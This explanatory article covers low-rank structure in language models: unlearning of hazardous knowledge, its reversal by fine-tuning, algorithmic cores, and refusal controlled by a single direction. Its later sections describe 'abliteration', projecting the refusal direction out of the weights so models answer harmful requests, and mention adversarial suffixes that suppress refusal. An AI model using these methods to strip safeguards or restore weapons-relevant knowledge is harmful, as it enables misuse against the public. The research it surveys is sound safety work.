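# Low-rank structure in language models and the targeted removal of capabilities

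## Directions, subspaces and rank, and what it means to remove a capability

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it represents each fragment of text as a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that some behaviours of these models, such as declining a harmful request, depend on a handful of directions in the space of those lists. Other behaviours appear or vanish after a very small change to the model's weights. Mathematicians call this kind of structure low-rank. It matters for safety because developers want to remove dangerous abilities from a model, such as knowledge that helps in making a biological weapon, without damaging its other abilities. If an ability sits in a small part of the model, removing it could be easy and precise, but restoring it could be just as easy.

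### Activations, weights and rank

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, the list has 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The vector for a token at a given layer is an activation. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) writes one such addition as

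x_post = x_pre + Wt

where x_pre is the running vector, t is an intermediate vector inside the layer, and W is a matrix of weights. Activations differ with every input. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same until somebody edits or retrains the model.

A direction is a vector v of length one in the space of activations. The component of an activation h along v is the dot product v·h, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, and its dimension is the number of independent directions among them.

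The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of full rank can produce any 4,096-dimensional vector, while a rank-one matrix can produce only multiples of a single vector. Almost every matrix in a trained network has full rank if one counts tiny effects, so it is more useful to measure how many directions account for most of the matrix's effect. Singular value decomposition does this by writing the matrix as W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions, and S holds one singular value for each pair, the factor by which W stretches that input. *Compressing Transformers* (Yu and Wu, 2023) explains that keeping the k largest singular values and dropping the others gives the best rank-k approximation to W. A small k is enough only when the singular values fall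 off quickly.

Principal components are the corresponding directions for a collection of activations, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. To find them, one runs the model on many tokens, subtracts the average activation, and decomposes the resulting table, which has one row per token. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* for Llama-3.1-8B on text about hazardous topics. The first few components, called dominant, accounted for the vast majority of the variance, and a long tail of minor components accounted for the rest.

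### Projecting out a direction

Deleting a direction from an activation takes one line of arithmetic. Measure the component along v, then subtract that much of v:

h' = h − (v·h)v

The vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of h = (1, 3, 6) along v is v·h = 0.6 + 2.4 + 0 = 3. Subtracting 3v = (1.8, 2.4, 0) from h leaves h' = (−0.8, 0.6, 6), which has no component along v because v·h' = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Removing this one direction changed two of the three entries, including the sign of the first. Projection preserves the part of h perpendicular to v, which need not line up with individual entries.

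One can get the same result by editing the weights once, instead of intervening every time the model runs. Suppose h came out of a weight matrix, so that h = Wt. Then

h' = Wt − v(vᵀWt) = (W − vvᵀW)t

and the matrix W' = W − vvᵀW produces the projected vector directly. The piece to subtract, vvᵀW, is the column v times the row vᵀW, so it has rank one. To see it in numbers, let W have the rows (2, −1), (1, 2) and (5, 1), and let t = (1, 1), which gives h = (1, 3, 6) as before. The row vᵀW comes to (2, 1). The piece to subtract has rows (1.2, 0.6), (1.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), all multiples of (2, 1). That leaves W' with rows (0.8, −1.6), (−0.6, 1.2) and (5, 1), and W't = (−0.8, 0.6, 6).

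In a real transformer, the layer adds Wt to a running vector, x_pre, that may already have a component along v. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* deals with this by editing every matrix that adds to the running vector. No earlier step then contributes a component along v, so x_pre has none, and the edited weights give exactly the same activations as projecting out v at every step. A "rank-one edit" in this sense is a rank-one change to each of many matrices, usually about 65 in a 32-layer model (two per layer, plus the one that turns tokens into vectors).

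The same edit can be used for more than removing dangerous capabilities. *SWEET* (2026) applies the formula to selected neurons and attention heads, with no further training, to make models rely less on misleading cues when they reason. The formula also extends to several directions. With perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix U, the projector is P = I − UUᵀ. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (Bini, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses P on either side of a weight matrix W. PW removes the chosen directions from the matrix's output, and WP removes them from its input. Deleting k directions either way changes W by a matrix of rank at most k.

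Adding vvᵀW to W' restores W exactly, so a rank-one change can undo a rank-one edit. Someone without the original weights would have to find the missing row vᵀW, or a substitute that works as well. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of data) is one way to look for it.

### Three objects that can be low-rank

Researchers use "low-rank" to describe the activations that a task uses, the weights themselves, and the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. These claims are easy to confuse, and the evidence for each is different.

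Studies have found that transformer activations occupy relatively few dimensions, while the weight matrices are closer to full rank. Yu and Wu found that in DeiT-B, a transformer for images, capturing 90% of the variance took a smaller share of the available dimensions for the layer outputs than for the weight matrices, which were nearly full rank. Bini and colleagues report that in transformers generally, activations lie in low-dimensional subspaces, while the singular values of the weights decay so slowly that simply cutting off the small ones severely degrades the model. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one 4,096-wide matrix of the language model Llama-2-7B, about 2,000 singular vectors were needed to account for 90% of the variance. A full-rank matrix can still produce low-dimensional outputs. If its inputs all lie in a ten-dimensional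 subspace, its outputs span at most ten dimensions.

Evidence is more mixed on whether training changes the weights by a low-rank amount. *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) reports that trained weights differ from their random starting values by a low-rank amount, even where the trained weights themselves are not low-rank. *Behemoth* (2026), which uses a small model and synthetic data, finds that when the model learns a single edit by ordinary fine-tuning, fewer than 40 of 256 directions capture 95% of the change in its matrices. But when Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of computer code, the change had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than people typically allow in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that permits only low-rank changes. The rank was already that high at the earliest checkpoint and grew with more data. The last two results may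 differ mostly because a single edit is much less to learn than 20 billion tokens of code.

Some of the high readings may also be artefacts of the measure. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counts the singular values of a fine-tuning update that exceed 1% of the largest, and gets 97% of full rank. The difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, scores 99.6%. A nearly full rank on such a measure is therefore little evidence of how many directions matter. A high-rank change also does not show that a low-rank one would have failed. Biderman and colleagues say of their own result that low-rank solutions may exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find them. In *Behemoth*, training only certain blocks reduced the rank of the change by as much as a factor of ten in some cases, and changes of quite different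 rank led to similar outcomes.

Evidence about one of these objects therefore does not settle questions about the others. The rank-one edit above can leave a 4,096-wide matrix with rank 4,095. A small subspace that holds most of the variance need not be the one that the model's output depends on. Bini and colleagues design their compression method around this difference, because methods that keep the high-variance directions can discard low-variance ones that the output needs. And a tiny weight change that switches a behaviour on may only be activating mechanisms spread across the whole model. Such a change shows how little is needed to produce the behaviour, but it is harder to determine how much would have to be deleted to remove it.

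### Capability and tendency, removal and suppression

A model's capabilities are what it knows and can do, while its tendencies are what it is inclined to do when asked. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) puts "concerning propensities," such as deceiving the user, in a separate category from "dual-use capabilities," such as offensive hacking. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) shows how much the two can differ in a single model. With production safeguards off, Grok 4.6 answered 90.0% of the biology questions correctly on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. In a separate test of its refusals, it turned down all of the dangerous biology requests. The model still has the knowledge when it refuses, so anyone who can disable the refusal can use that knowledge. In many models, disabling refusal takes little more than projecting out one direction.

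Machine unlearning attempts to delete the knowledge itself, by changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour without being retrained from scratch. Here too, removing something differs from merely suppressing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three levels. With behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material under ordinary prompts, but the knowledge may persist in its weights. The survey puts most gradient-based methods at this level. With attenuation, the internal traces are weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. True forgetting would hold even against someone with full access to the weights, and the survey calls it an open challenge. Ideally, according to Xiao and colleagues, the unlearned model's weights should carry almost no information about the deleted data.

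A model can stop giving an answer without losing the underlying information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model after unlearning facts about fictitious authors. When asked for the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, the model had largely lost the ability to produce the answer sentence. But when the experimenters supplied the opening words of that sentence and left out only the name, the model filled it in correctly, with a leakage score of 0.9, so unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the same effect in a toy network that compresses a list of features into a smaller hidden vector and then reconstructs them. Training makes the network stop reporting one feature, and the recovery step changes a single number, the bias on that feature's output. The experiment held the compressing half of the network fixed,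 which guaranteed that the information would survive there. It shows that a network can stop reporting a feature while still representing it internally, but not how common this is in language models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, concludes that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

### How researchers measure a removal

Unlearning experiments start from two bodies of data. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains what it should keep. Training usually minimises a sum with one term for each:

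L = L_forget + α·L_retain

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU. Its forget term pushes activations on hazardous text towards an unrelated vector, its retain term penalises any drift in activations on harmless text, and α sets the balance between them. The choice of data matters as much as the formula. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) examined requests to stop a model from reproducing a given song or book. Assembling the forget set in the obvious way, by searching the training corpus for matching words or passages, often led to weak suppression. The data chosen also determined what else the model lost.

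Li and colleagues also built the standard test of the targeted knowledge. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test is a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions withheld as too sensitive to publish, and accuracy was similar to that on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. A low score is fair evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may be unable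 to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

The usual measure of the abilities a model should keep is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-choice questions across 57 subjects from law to physics. In the preprint of the WMDP paper, an earlier form of RMU took Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP biology, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. That average hides collateral damage in the subjects closest to the target. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions fell steeply, but two subjects have little effect on an average over 57.

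A good removal must eliminate the target capability, leave the rest of the model intact, and prevent fine-tuning from restoring the capability. Results from Xiao and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B show that a method can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

| Model | WMDP cyber | MMLU | WMDP cyber after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6% | 65.1% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 52.8% | 54.6% |
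| RMU, with dominant directions filtered out of each weight update | 28.0% | 64.1% | 50.5% |

Plain RMU brings the cyber score close to guessing but lowers general knowledge by 12 points. The filtered version lowers general knowledge by only one point and looks excellent on the first two columns, but fine-tuning restores about three quarters of the drop in its cyber score. For this test, Xiao and colleagues unlearned the whole forget set, fine-tuned the model on 80% of it, and measured accuracy on the other 20%. They split the data so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. The model therefore learned few of its correct answers from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that most of them had stayed in the weights after unlearning.

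How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests and decide whether to offer fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that if the company does offer it, it can run unlearning again on a customer's fine-tuned version before serving it. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls. Anyone can download the model, disable its refusals and fine-tune it on whatever they like, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident.

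## Small subspaces that carry a whole computation

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied several narrow tasks and found, for each one, a small subspace of the model's activations that carries the whole computation, called an algorithmic core. A core is sufficient if the model can still perform the task with only those directions left in its activations, and necessary if removing them reduces performance to about chance. In the hardest task Schiffman studied, destroying the behaviour required removing two to five times as many directions as the model needed to perform it.

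### How to find a core

Since high variance alone does not make a direction matter to the output, Schiffman's method, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), looks for directions along which the activations vary and to which the output is also sensitive. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on N inputs, record the activation at one layer for each, and subtract the average. The results form a matrix H with one row per input and D columns, where D is the width of the activations.
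2. Choose a function f that turns an activation into K outputs that matter for the task, such as the scores of the possible next tokens. For each input, compute the derivatives of f, which give the change in each output per small change in each entry of the activation. Stacking these tables gives a matrix J with NK rows and D columns.
3. Take the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ.
4. Keep the r columns of U with the largest singular values, written U_r, and map them back into activation space. The core is the span of HᵀU_r. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the core, then P = QQᵀ projects onto it.
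5. Intervene while the model runs. Taking each activation h relative to the average, replace it with Ph to test sufficiency, and with h − Ph to test necessity.

Suppose the activations vary independently along three directions, with spreads of 10, 2 and 1, and the output's sensitivities to those directions are 0.1, 3 and 0. In this simple case, each singular value is the spread times the sensitivity, which gives 1, 6 and 0. Principal component analysis would rank the first direction highest, while ACE picks the second.

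ACE ranks the directions without deleting anything, so the deletions in step five are an independent test of the ranking. They are a weaker test of the core's size, because in two of the four tasks Schiffman also used deletions to decide how many directions to include.

### Two tasks with small, removable cores

The first task was to predict a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol repeats with probability 0.75 and is otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. The best possible predictor is right 75% of the time, and random guessing 25%. Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations and found a three-dimensional core in each. Accuracy stayed at 74.8% with only the core left and fell to between 24% and 26% with the core deleted. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect.

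The three cores lay in almost perpendicular parts of activation space, at angles of 75 to 89 degrees to one another, but they held the same information. After a linear change of coordinates, matching coordinates in two models had correlations between 0.93 and nearly 1. Random subspaces also produced two high correlations out of three, but their third averaged only 0.16. The rule that carried each core from one token to the next also had almost the same eigenvalues as the chain. Because a core's location in one model doesn't show where it lies in another, removing it would require searching each model separately, even when the models share an architecture and training data.

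Schiffman then tested subject–verb agreement in real language models. After "The key to the cabinets", a model should prefer "is" to "are", even though the nearer noun is plural. The function f was the combined score of "are" and "were" minus that of "is" and "was". In all six models tested, from GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion), a single direction in a late layer was enough to carry this computation.

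Schiffman measured agreement by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a plural prompt a higher plural score than a singular prompt. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the model always ranks the two prompts the wrong way round. The intact models scored 0.81 to 0.93. Keeping only the one direction raised the scores to between 0.92 and nearly 1, and deleting it lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.24. Flipping the direction, which reverses each activation's component along it, lowered them to below 0.10. On "The key next to the cabinets", flipping cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. During open-ended writing, it also caused errors with "has" and "have", which were not used to define f.

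The scores after deletion are below the 0.5 expected from a model with no information about number. Some information must therefore have survived and favoured the wrong answer. Schiffman paired each subject in the prompts with a noun of the opposite number, and the edited models may have started making the verb agree with that noun. If so, the edit removed the correct behaviour and exposed a cruder one that was already there.

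### When a behaviour survives deletion

Indirect object identification takes more steps. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". The model has to notice which name occurs twice and then choose the other one. Schiffman first looked for a core only at the final token, and found one of 7 to 21 dimensions in each of the same six models. Keeping only this core preserved the behaviour, and flipping it made the models pick the wrong name almost every time. But deleting it left the score between 0.80 and 1.00. The models could therefore do the task without this subspace, although the flipping test alone would have suggested that they depended on it.

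Removing a direction can also reduce a behavior without eliminating it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) examines a direction that can derail an 80-layer model's responses. Projecting it out at every layer reduced the number of derailed responses from 21 of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another, while projecting out a random direction made almost no difference.

To remove indirect object identification, Schiffman had to intervene at both the repeated name in an earlier layer and the final token in a later one. The table gives the total dimensions across both sites. "Enough to perform" is the size at which the core preserves the behaviour when kept and reverses it when flipped. "Needed to remove" is the size at which deletion lowers the score to 0.55 or less on the prompts used to find the core. The last column shows the score on new sentences with new names after the same deletion.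 The intact models scored above 0.99 on these sentences.

| Model | Width | Enough to perform | Needed to remove | Score after removal, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 6 | 16 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 49 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 23 | 62 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 24 | 67 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 26 | 143 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 51 | 108 | 0.68 |

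Even 143 dimensions are only 4% of Gemma-2's width, and the choice of dimensions matters. In Llama-3.1, deleting 67 principal components instead of the core left the score at 1.00. Of these interventions, deletion carried over least well to new prompts. Keeping only the core still gave scores above 0.99 on those prompts, and flipping either site alone still reversed the answers, but deleting the core left the three largest models well above chance. This is a problem for removing dangerous capabilities, because the removal has to work on prompts that nobody has thought of yet.

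### Why training stores a computation many times

The clearest explanation for the gap comes from a much simpler task, adding two numbers modulo 53. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The models first memorised the training examples. After around 800 passes through the training data, they abruptly began to get unseen sums right, a transition known as grokking. A core appeared at the same time. It treated numbers as angles on a circle, so that adding became rotating. One rotation frequency is enough to solve the task, and 26 are available.

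With weight decay left on, the core grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 by epoch 20,000. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but the number that had to be deleted to stop it rose steeply. At epoch 2,000, ten dimensions were enough to perform the task, and 18 had to be deleted to stop it. By the end, the models were using nearly all 26 frequencies. When Schiffman switched weight decay off at epoch 900 in copies of the same models, the core stayed compact.

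It seems paradoxical that a penalty on large weights should make the solution bigger, but the arithmetic is straightforward. Let α_k be the strength with which the network uses frequency k, and let ψ_k = 1 − cos(2πk/53) be what one unit of that frequency adds to the margin, the lead of the correct answer over a wrong one. Once the network gets everything right, weight decay dominates training and drives it towards the smallest weights that keep a margin of at least δ:

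minimise Σ α_k² subject to Σ α_k ψ_k ≥ δ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin is at most ‖α‖·‖ψ‖, so a margin of δ requires ‖α‖² to be at least δ²/‖ψ‖². Equality holds only when α is proportional to ψ, which gives α = δψ/‖ψ‖². Every ψ_k is positive, so this minimum-norm solution uses every frequency.

In a simplified case, four mechanisms each add one unit of margin per unit of strength, and the total margin must be 1. Weight decay penalises the square of each mechanism's strength. Using one mechanism at strength 1 gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while using all four at strength 0.25 gives 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, so weight decay favours the spread-out version. Deleting one of the four then leaves a margin of 0.75, and deleting three leaves 0.25, which still puts the correct answer ahead. Because any one mechanism is sufficient, an attacker or a developer would have to delete all four to stop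 the behaviour.

The argument assumes that the mechanisms use nearly separate sets of weights, and any overlap reduces the saving. It also relies on a symmetry of modular addition that supplies 26 equivalent ways to do the same thing, and nobody has shown that grammar or chemistry offers anything similar. Schiffman says only that the extra dimensions in indirect object identification are "perhaps" a result of the same process. There is some independent support for redundancy in language models, though. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons tied to the pattern of "an" followed by a vowel, with most other neurons in the same layers switched off. Deleting all six changed the model's predictions from normal by a KL divergence of 4.56 (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions). Restoring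 one of them cut the divergence to 0.68, and also restoring any one of several others cut it to 0.07, about the same as restoring all six.

If weight decay makes the core less compact over time, the best time to remove a capability might be soon after the model learns it. Schiffman suggests reducing weight decay at that point to keep the core compact, but the aim is to understand the model rather than edit it.

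### What a deletion proves

A behaviour may survive a deletion because other components compensate, even without redundant copies. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, made another layer's effect grow to compensate. Earlier researchers had noticed "backup heads" that did the same in GPT-2 Small during indirect object identification. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that some components were already counteracting the deleted one, which would explain the compensation without assuming that the network detects and repairs damage.

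They asked four models to judge statements true or false and varied the strength λ of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. At λ = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it was absent, and at −1 it was reversed. The contribution of a later component to the correct answer followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a component has own = 1 and γ = −3. Normally it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the correct answer. When the main signal is removed, it contributes +1. The behaviour gains three units of support, although nothing has switched on to repair the damage. Of 81 later directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, as in this example. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten components tested fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights. Some of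 that task's resistance to removal may therefore come from counterweights rather than spare copies, and counting the dimensions needed to destroy a task does not distinguish between the two.

A successful deletion can also mislead. Researchers often look for a variable with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read it from the activations, and then delete the direction the probe uses. Jiang (2026) did this in *Refit the Probe*, using small networks trained to track variables such as the nesting depth of a sequence of brackets. Deleting the direction lowered a transformer's accuracy on the brackets by nearly a third, but a new probe trained on the edited activations still read the depth perfectly.

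Jiang explains this with an example in which the network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Projecting that entry out leaves (0, y). The task then fails only if later layers relied on the first entry, though y is still there either way. For a proper test, Jiang repeatedly trained a probe, deleted its direction and trained another, until no linear probe could beat chance. Deleting the whole subspace found this way made two pretrained models lose 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random subspaces of the same size.

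Schiffman deletes a whole subspace rather than a single probe direction, which makes the test stronger, but notes that the rest of the activation may still contain information about the task even if the subspace passes. Deleting a "necessary" core may therefore suppress a behaviour without erasing the knowledge behind it.

### Small cores in models that use most of their dimensions

How much of its activation space a language model uses depends on the measure, so these cores alone don't show that it uses only a small part. For example, suppose a set of activations has one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1. The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, is 199/100, or about 2 out of a possible 100. The effective rank, which is based on how evenly the singular values are spread, is about 88.

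Published results split in the same way. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds low stable rank throughout Llama 70B in the vectors that attention layers compute from each token. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum for the outputs of attention layers, but about 90% for feed-forward outputs and for the running vector to which every layer adds. They also found that, in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the model's ability to predict text took 39% of the dimensions of the attention output and 97% of those of the running vector. So a single direction can control verb agreement in a model that needs nearly all of its dimensions for text in general. The model uses the other dimensions for other things, which is one reason to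 expect more unintended damage as the deleted subspace grows.

The singular values of the weights decay slowly. *VeFA* (2025) finds that in three pretrained models, including GPT-2 Medium, capturing 99% of the sum of squared singular values takes about two thirds of the singular directions. The size of a singular value is also a poor guide to its importance. When Bini and colleagues removed 70% of the weights in Llama-2-7B's linear layers, a conventional choice of directions raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 5.5 to 222.8. Learning which directions to drop, with the same number dropped from each layer, raised it only to 10.9. The learned choice dropped more directions with large singular values and kept more with small ones.

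*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) connects this spread to weight decay. Xu trained small transformers on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 at once. Keeping only the top 50 singular directions of each matrix's change during training preserved about 88% of the change by squared size, but left accuracy at chance. With stronger weight decay, the singular directions needed for accuracy ranked lower. In the smallest model, keeping 64 directions per matrix gave 67% accuracy under the weakest weight decay and 3.5% under the strongest.

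Yet the same training runs were simple in another sense, in that two to six directions were enough to rebuild a model with over 95% of the original accuracy. Xu found these directions by treating all the weights together as one long vector, so each direction is a coordinated change to every matrix. Deleting any one of the important directions destroyed all three skills, which would make them useless for targeted removal. Xu could separate the skills by using directions in which the weights most affected one task's errors. Deleting ten such directions for addition left the other two tasks within one percentage point of normal accuracy but lowered accuracy on addition by only 10 to 35 points.

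### Deleting small components can reveal answers

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth Is in There*, found that deleting a weight matrix's small singular components can improve a model's accuracy. Their method, LASER, replaces a single matrix in a trained model with a low-rank approximation, without further training. It raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, from 13.3% to 24.1% on a set of factual questions. The gains came mainly from reducing feed-forward matrices in later layers, while reducing early ones did harm. GPT-J also improved from 70.9% to 97.5% at inferring gender from short biographies, but it did not improve on HotPotQA, a set of harder questions with longer answers.

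To see what they had deleted, Sharma and colleagues ran GPT-J with only the small components of the matrix. On questions that LASER had corrected, the model gave either common words such as "the" or a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when asked for someone's native tongue. They hypothesise that the large and small components produce conflicting answers, and that combining them yields a common word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) reports that truncating feed-forward layers similarly shifts a model's output from generic words to an answer inferred from the context.

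The small components also carry some useful information, however. LASER slightly worsened GPT-J's general text prediction, raising its perplexity from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. *SMoA* (2026) cites experiments by Staats and colleagues in which removing small singular values could raise perplexity, especially in models that had already been fine-tuned.

The corrected answers were already in the model, although a test of the intact model would have scored them as unknown. Most concerned facts that appear rarely in the training data. Deleting part of a matrix made them available. This is a concern for unlearning because a low-rank edit intended to remove some knowledge could in principle make other knowledge available in the same way.

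### Facts need more room than procedures

Agreement and modular addition are procedures in which one rule covers every case. Hazardous knowledge of the kind WMDP tests is largely a collection of separate facts. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) provides some evidence that facts take up more dimensions than procedures. Zhong and Andreas froze the interior of a transformer at its random starting values and trained only the first stage, which turns tokens into vectors, and the last, which turns vectors into predictions. Since the interior could not learn, training could succeed only by steering the inputs into a subspace where the random layers already computed something useful. They call this subspace selection.

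With 1,024-dimensional activations, these random models scored 100% on four algorithmic tasks: modular addition, ten-digit addition, checking whether brackets balance, and looking up a value earlier in the input. Such tasks can require very few dimensions, and Zhong and Andreas describe a way to do modular addition in six. The random models were much worse at memorisation. Given about 262,000 arbitrary input-output pairs, a random model of width 128 learned 4.5%, while a fully trained one of the same width learned 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 predicted text only about as well as a fully trained one of width 32.

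The activations support the same conclusion, though less consistently. In the random models, the top ten principal components held 75% to 86% of the variance for balancing brackets, about 25% to 28% for memorisation and 30% to 43% for the stories. But they held only 21% to 31% for the lookup task, which the random models solved perfectly, so a low share does not by itself mean that a task needs many dimensions. In a more direct experiment, random models imitated other small transformers. Their error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 32, which suggests that subspace selection works only for computations that fit in a small space.

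These models are tiny and have an unusual handicap, so they are weak evidence about a large model's knowledge of virology. Still, they are a reason to doubt that such knowledge has a core as small as the one for verb agreement. Schiffman's own experiments cannot settle the question, because none of them involved a hazardous capability. ACE also requires someone to express a question as a formula before it can find a core. The formula for agreement needs the scores of four words, but a formula for "helps to make a pathogen more dangerous" is much harder to write. A multiple-choice test would supply a rough formula, the score of the correct letter minus the scores of the others, but the resulting core might have more to do with choosing letters than with biology.

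Safeguards may be easier to isolate than knowledge. Refusal, for example, appears to occupy a small subspace in many models. Schiffman warns that anyone with a model's weights could use the same procedure to weaken a safeguard of this kind.

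## Refusal as one direction, and the evidence for several

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction controlled refusal in each of the 13 open models they tested. Later researchers have found several directions that affect refusal, and have separated refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful. Most of these findings are compatible with the original one, because many signals inside a model can feed into a single later step that determines whether it refuses.

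### The original finding

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

This difference-in-means vector points from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. When the researchers projected it out of the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to comply. When they added it to the activations for 100 harmless instructions, the models refused them. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights.

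Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, repeated the removal test on 550 harmful questions. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for deleting the direction from the weights.) Llama-2-7B's refusal rate fell from 100% to 20.7%, and Qwen2.5-3B's fell from 93.1% to 15.1%.

General abilities hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, Arditi and colleagues found that MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

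Some evidence suggests that the direction also matters when nobody intervenes on it. Appending certain strings of characters to a harmful request can make a model comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length did not. That experiment covered only one model and one such string.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. They showed that adding the direction triggers refusal, but not that the direction alone can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. "Sufficient" is therefore a weaker claim here than in Schiffman's experiments, where models had to do the task with only the core left. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say that the direction's meaning is unclear, since it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

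One of their results also suggests that something besides this direction contributes to refusal. With Llama-2-7B's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), deleting the direction led the model to give harmful answers to only 22.6% of test requests, compared with 79.9% without the prompt. The prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its content did not fully explain the difference.

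### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until deleting it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and deleting it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. Given perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, the region is

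{λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0}

which is a cone. In two dimensions, it is the wedge between two perpendicular arrows. The weights cannot be negative because reversing a refusal direction would work against refusal.

The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and deleted them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and this happened faster in small models. This may be because larger models have wider activations (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which leave room for more distinct directions.

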